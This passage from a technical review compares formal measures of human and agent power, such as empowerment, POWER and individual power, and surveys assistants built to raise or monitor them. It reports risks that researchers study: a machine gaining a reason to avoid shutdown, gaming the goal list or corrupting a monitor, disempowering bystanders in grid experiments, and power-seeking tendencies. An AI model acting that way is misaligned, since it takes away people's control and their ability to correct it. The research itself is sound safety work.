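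$Q(s,g,a)$ is how well the person expects action $a$ to serve goal $g$ in state $s$. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the action that looks best. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the one that looks best. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary between states, so the same person could have less power when tired than when rested.

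The person's expectations can also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham (2025) use two separate estimates of the person's success. The person's own estimate determines what they do, while the AI system's estimate determines their power. Someone with swapped buttons could expect to succeed nine times in ten but have a capability of 0.

Modeling mistakes changes which sets of options count as good. Suppose a person chooses once from a menu and is ten times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. The larger the menu, the more likely they are to pick something else. The table shows the results, ignoring delay.

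| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment | Individual power, $\zeta=2$ | POWER relative to this behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 1 bit | 0.73 bits | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 2 bits | 1.24 bits | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 3.17 bits | 1.47 bits | 0.700 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 4.91 bits | 0.98 bits | 0.608 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.64 bits | −0.25 bits | 0.540 |

Empowerment keeps rising because it assumes that the person can use every option. Individual power is highest at nine options, which matches Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size, $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, with $e^\beta = 10$. With IID rewards, POWER relative to the same behaviour is highest at five or six options.

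The peak in individual power also depends on $\zeta$. At $\zeta=1$, adding options never lowers individual power, because the extra goals more than make up for the extra mistakes. POWER relative to the person's behaviour peaks without any such parameter, because a mistake replaces the best option with an average one.

Being asked "Are you sure?" can increase power for a similar reason. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants A or B but gives the wrong order one time in ten. With a discount rate of 0.99, their capability for each goal is 0.891 if the machine obeys at once. If the machine asks them to confirm, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, their capability rises to 0.964. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because it takes longer and gives them another chance to make a mistake. Confirming only delays a person who never gives the wrong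 order.

Labels can matter even more. Suppose one button reliably turns a lamp red and another reliably turns it green, but the buttons are unlabelled, and a person who doesn't know which is which presses one at random. With $\zeta=2$, the person's individual power is −1 bit, the same as if a coin toss decided the colour. Correct labels raise it to 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without labels, since the buttons do the same things.

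### The cost of using a model

These gains depend on the model being accurate. Suppose the person choosing from the menu of 100 options is only ten times as likely to pick what they want as any particular alternative, but the model uses a factor of a thousand. The modeled chance of success is then 0.91 instead of 0.09. With $\zeta=2$, the calculated individual power is 6.37 bits instead of −0.25, so someone who can hardly use the menu appears to have almost complete control.

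Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training an AI system's model of the world could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about how humans behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that their guarantees apply to the modelled person, and to the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

The model is difficult to check because it has to describe what a person would do for every goal in the goal family, including goals the person never has. If someone never wanted to leave their town, we can watch how they look for a job there and see whether they succeed, but we can't observe how they would have looked for one abroad. POWER relative to an agent's abilities is difficult to check for the same reason, since pol must return a policy for every reward function in the distribution.

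In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham model people as expecting the machine to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They say they include this assumption not for realism but for the incentives it creates, such as a reason for the machine to label its buttons properly. This may be a good way to design a machine's objective, but it makes the resulting number a less reliable measure of how much power people have.

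Leaving out a model of what the agent knows doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary POWER assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham note that empowerment corresponds, in a sense, to a fully rational person. For a burglar at a safe or a buyer choosing a lottery ticket, that assumption is much further from the truth than a rough model of what they know. Assuming no mistakes is more useful for asking what somebody could do with more time or better instructions.

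With a behaviour model, individual power with $\zeta=1$ is also no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit on empowerment, because that guarantee requires the person to always pick the best action. For the person choosing from menus, individual power is 0.86 bits with two options, where empowerment is 1 bit, and 3.20 bits with 100 options, where empowerment is 6.64 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' chain of inequalities still holds, because they prove it for whatever behaviour the model describes, but its lower limit on the device with the swapped buttons falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

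## What happens when a machine is built to raise or track one of these measures?

The simplest machine of this kind raises its own empowerment. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prepares an agent for a goal it learns about later. Their agents first practised on a grid where the only reward was the empowerment of each cell, and then had to learn the way to a particular cell. To avoid choosing a single horizon, Schneider and colleagues added up endpoint empowerment over all horizons, with less weight on longer ones. The prepared agents needed less practice than agents that started from scratch when both used basic learning algorithms, but the preparation made no clear difference with PPO, a stronger and widely used algorithm.

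Eysenbach and colleagues had proved that, in an idealised setting, the best starting behaviour is the random mixture that attains the channel capacity. On the grid, agents given this start did better than agents given none, but agents adapted faster if they had instead learned to move to cells with high empowerment.

### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

A robot can also try to keep a person's empowerment high, so that it can help without guessing what that person wants. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed this as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves. Their robot considers three quantities: its own empowerment, which gives it a reason to avoid damage; the person's empowerment, which gives it a reason to protect them; and a measure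 of how well it responds to what the person does. They demonstrated the idea in small proof-of-principle scenarios. The robot doesn't need to understand language, but somebody has to decide how much each quantity counts when they conflict.

Calculating capacity is slow, so later researchers looked for substitutes. In a user study in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), people steered a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander while an assistant shared the controls. From each state, a program simulated ten random continuations and measured the variance of the craft's final positions. The assistant received a bonus for states where this variance was high.

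Variance is a rough substitute for capacity because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. An agent that can reach only −1 or +1 has a variance of 1 and an empowerment of 1 bit. An agent that can reach nine evenly spaced points from −1 to +1 has an empowerment of 3.17 bits but a variance of only 0.42. Gusts of wind also increase the variance, although the pilot can't control them.

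Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the variance with an estimate of mutual information. They call their quantity effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,I(A_t;S^+\mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $A_t$ is the person's next action and $S^+$ is the state at a random later time, with distant times less likely. Like the actual empowerment that Abel studies, this quantity does not involve maximizing over ways of acting, so it is not a capacity.

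To estimate empowerment, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to distinguish the future state that followed a given moment from states taken from elsewhere in the data. One network takes the person's action as input and another does not. When training succeeds, the difference between the two networks' scores is, up to a constant, $\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)}$, and the average of this logarithm is the mutual information. The assistant uses the difference as its reward and learns by trial and error. Nobody has to list action sequences or write down a model of the world.

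The assistant was first tested on a grid where a simulated person had to get past movable obstacles. With two obstacles, it eventually did about as well as the method of Du and colleagues, though it learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten, it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The assistant was also tested in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players. The table shows the average scores.

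| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Variance method | Inferring the person's reward | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The new assistant scored 21 to 40 per cent higher than the random one. In one kitchen it waited for its partner to put an onion in a pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. The objective rewards following the partner's lead in this way. No real people took part in these experiments.

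Myers and colleagues also prove a guarantee about reward. If $\mathcal J$ is the value that the person obtains on average over possible reward functions, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better action, then for a sufficiently patient person

$$\mathcal J\ \ge\ \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal E},\qquad e\approx2.718.$$

The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the possible rewards are spread evenly over the states. The second assumption is strong. In the hall with four doors and seven switches, it would make most of the person's possible goals about the switches. The bound is also loose. For a given amount of effective empowerment, it guarantees less to someone who chooses more reliably, even though that person should do better.

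Dropping the maximum creates another problem. Someone who knows exactly what to do next, and does it predictably, has almost no effective empowerment, so an assistant could raise the figure by leading them into situations where they behave less predictably. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that some goals reduce a person's options. For example, having a small child limits parents' choice of holidays, but people would not want an assistant to discourage them from having children.

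### What happens to bystanders

An assistant that helps one person can hinder another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on five-by-five grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared somewhere else. One assistant learned to raise the user's effective empowerment, and another learned to help the user reach their goal. Neither assistant took the bystander into account.

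To measure the bystander's influence, Yang and colleagues fixed the bystander's first move, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculated how much about that first move could be inferred from the bystander's final position. They averaged this over the game and compared the average with that for an assistant that acted at random. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the bystander had less influence with the trained assistant. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

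| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others built a narrow passage out of boxes and stayed inside it. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user didn't need that corner.

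Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite only the range in the middle column, 27 to 56 per cent. The goal-directed assistant disempowered the bystander in more layouts in every row, though the difference was statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants. Without that comparison, the disempowerment can look like a fault of empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for the big gap in the last row. When the program calculates the user's empowerment, it already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowerment-based assistant gains little by freezing the bystander. Freezing the bystander helps the goal-directed assistant because it removes an obstacle.

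The percentages also don't show how much influence bystanders lost. Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would be expected to score about 50 per cent. The study's best-supported finding is that the choice of objective matters, since different objectives gave rates of 27 and 96 per cent on the same kinds of layout. Yang and colleagues also prove that the bystander loses influence if the assistant takes enough actions that help the user at the bystander's expense and nothing else makes up for them. The proof involves little more than adding up gains and losses, and it doesn't predict how often such actions occur.

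As a remedy, they tried an assistant that maximises the sum of both people's effective empowerment. They used 110 other layouts, in which an agent had to fetch a key before entering its goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Overall, the bystander collected more reward and the user collected less.

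### Raising the power of a whole population

When individual power is added up in bits, one person's large gain can outweigh another's loss of all choice. Suppose a user and a bystander can each choose among four goals and be certain of achieving the one they choose, so each has 2 bits of individual power. If a machine gave the user 1,024 such goals (10 bits) and left the bystander with one (0 bits), the total would rise from 4 bits to 10.

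Heitzig and Potham design their objective to prevent such trades. They combine the individual power $I_h$ of everyone affected into

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

With $\xi=1$, the value they suggested in 2025, a person who can choose among $k$ certain goals adds $1/k$ to the sum. In the example, the sum rises from 1/4 + 1/4 to 1/1,024 + 1, so $P$ falls from 1 to just below 0 and the machine has a reason not to make the trade. More generally, if two people have equal power and one loses a whole bit, no finite gain for the other can make up for it.

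The objective treats time similarly, adding a penalty of $2^{-\eta P}$ for each future moment. With $\eta=2$ and no discounting, two moments with $P=1$ give a total penalty of 0.5, while one with $P=0$ and one with $P=2$ give 1.06, so having more power later doesn't make up for a period of powerlessness. The objective applies the same caution to uncertain futures.

The machine maximises this objective only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. If one action has half the expected loss of another, the machine is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely to choose it, where $\beta_r$ is a parameter that the designer sets. Choosing between just these two actions, it picks the better one 67 per cent of the time with $\beta_r=1$ and 97 per cent of the time with $\beta_r=5$. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation to try to limit the damage if the machine's model is wrong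 and the action that looks best is actually harmful.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) prove that their axioms lead to several of these formulas, but they base their predictions about the machine's behaviour on arguments from simplified situations. They expect it to communicate clearly, follow orders, accept correction, respect social norms, avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly. They reason, for example, that a commitment to stop whenever somebody shouts "stop" makes people better at reaching many different goals, because people in their model prepare for the worst action that the machine hasn't ruled out. The machine can therefore benefit from making the commitment without knowing what anyone wants.

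The expected behaviours can also conflict. Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to protect itself from harm, since people can do more with its help. But this gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, at least if its model predicts that people would have less power without it. Whether it would still accept correction depends on how much the ability to stop it adds to people's power in that model. The 2025 paper describes ways to compute the objective, but the 2026 paper leaves large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

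The choice of goal family is another weak point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a machine maximising people's ability to attain goals can game this choice, a problem they take up in a separate manuscript. Under the formula for individual power, a person who can make a lamp red or green has 1 bit. If the family distinguished eight versions of each colour by some trivial detail that the person could also control, they would have 4 bits. A machine that can influence the list of goals can therefore raise its score without helping anyone.

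Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. Their disclaimer does not prove that all three are dangerous, but the free switches and the swapped buttons show how the first two can fail.

### Penalties and monitors

A machine can also pursue an ordinary task while a penalty discourages it from changing what is attainable. Turner's method for this, attainable utility preservation, uses a sample of $n$ auxiliary goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the penalty for action $a$ is

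$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\text{wait})\right|,$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value that the agent could still obtain for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking the action. Because of the absolute values, gains and losses don't cancel. An action that adds 0.3 for one goal and takes away 0.3 for another leaves the average unchanged, as it would leave POWER unchanged, but it incurs a penalty of 0.3.

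Heitzig and Potham point out that this method is based on the agent's own abilities, not people's. A robot that locks a door and has the only key may lose almost none of its abilities, while everyone else loses access to the room.

Measuring people's power without maximising it avoids some of the trouble. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on goal revelation that engineers could estimate from records of how people use a system. It needs two figures. The first, $\bar P$, is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing. The second, $\bar K$, is how many of the $N$ possible goals a session satisfies on average, intended or not. The limit is

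$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

For example, suppose there are eight goals and each session satisfies two of them on average, so a randomly chosen goal is satisfied a quarter of the time. If people achieve what they want in 80 per cent of sessions, the limit is 0.96 bits. At 50 per cent it is 0.21 bits, and at 25 per cent it is zero, because the goal people pursue is then satisfied no more often than a randomly chosen one.

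But if people never achieve what they want, the limit rises again, to 0.42 bits, because consistent failure also gives information about their goals. Whoever reads the monitor must therefore check that the success rate is above chance. The records must also include the goal each person was pursuing, which may be missing if the system doesn't ask for it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against rewarding a system for raising this number, since the system could then corrupt the measurement.

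### What the measures cost to compute

The amount of computation needed depends on noise, the horizon and how many goals count. The table gives the main calculation for each measure when a model of the world is available.

| Measure | Main calculation | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint empowerment without noise | Count the reachable states | Number of states |
| Endpoint empowerment with noise, actions fixed in advance | Find the best mixture of action sequences | Number of sequences |
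| Trajectory empowerment with feedback, all states visible | Find the best mixture of actions in each state, working backwards | States and steps |
| POWER | Find an optimal policy for each sampled reward function | Number of samples |
| Individual power | Find each person's chance of attaining each goal | People, goals and the model of behaviour |

In the hall with the doors and switches, the person has twelve possible actions at every step, which gives 1,728 action sequences of three steps and about 62 billion of ten. Working backwards through the hall's 640 states over ten steps takes only 76,800 evaluations of an action for each goal. Four room goals therefore take about 307,000 evaluations, and a ten-step version of POWER with 1,000 sampled reward functions takes about 77 million. Without noise, endpoint empowerment takes the least computation, because one pass through the reachable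 states is enough.

For a single choice, mutual information is a concave function of the action probabilities, so a search can't get stuck at an inferior peak, and the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. This remains true after subtracting Heitzig and Potham's (2025) penalty for noise. They are therefore mistaken, in this case, to say that capacity is harder to compute because the optimisation problem is non-convex. The difficulty comes from the number of action sequences.

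Sampling reward functions makes POWER easier to estimate than its definition suggests. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard error with 1,000 sampled reward functions is at most 0.016, however many states there are. Reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. In large worlds, finding even one optimal policy is difficult, so researchers must approximate POWER, as they do empowerment. Schneider and colleagues leave efficient estimation of empowerment at scale to future work.

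### Does POWER predict what agents do?

In small worlds, POWER usually matches intuitions about good positions. Suppose an agent in a maze with IID rewards can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. If the agent is very impatient, only the next step matters, so its POWER is about 2/3 in a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a junction of three corridors. For a more patient agent, the distance to the rest of the maze also matters, and POWER is highest in a few central cells rather than at scattered junctions.

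Whether a patient agent heads for those cells can depend on its goal. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can go north or north-east. Going north leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour for two thirds of goals.

If the detour takes one extra step, an agent with one of those goals loses at most $1-\gamma$ by going north, or 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. For the other third of goals, only the northern route leads to the best outcome, and an agent that goes north-east loses 1/4 on average. An agent that doesn't yet know its goal should therefore go north, even though most agents that know theirs should go north-east. POWER is a good guide to keeping options open, but to predict an agent's choice, we have to count the goals for which each action is best.

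In other worlds, the choice with more POWER is also optimal for more goals. For example, if north led to three lasting outcomes and north-east to two different ones, north would have more POWER and be optimal for three goals in five. Turner and colleagues prove such tendencies only for worlds with suitable symmetries.

Applying their theorems to trained AI systems takes further assumptions, because training uses a particular reward function and need not produce an optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to non-optimal agents that can easily be redirected towards other outcomes by changing their parameters. The extended results still hold only for most parameter settings, and training may not pick a typical one. Turner also argued in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward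 shapes a trained agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave them more choices later, but he considers this at best weak support for predictions of catastrophe.
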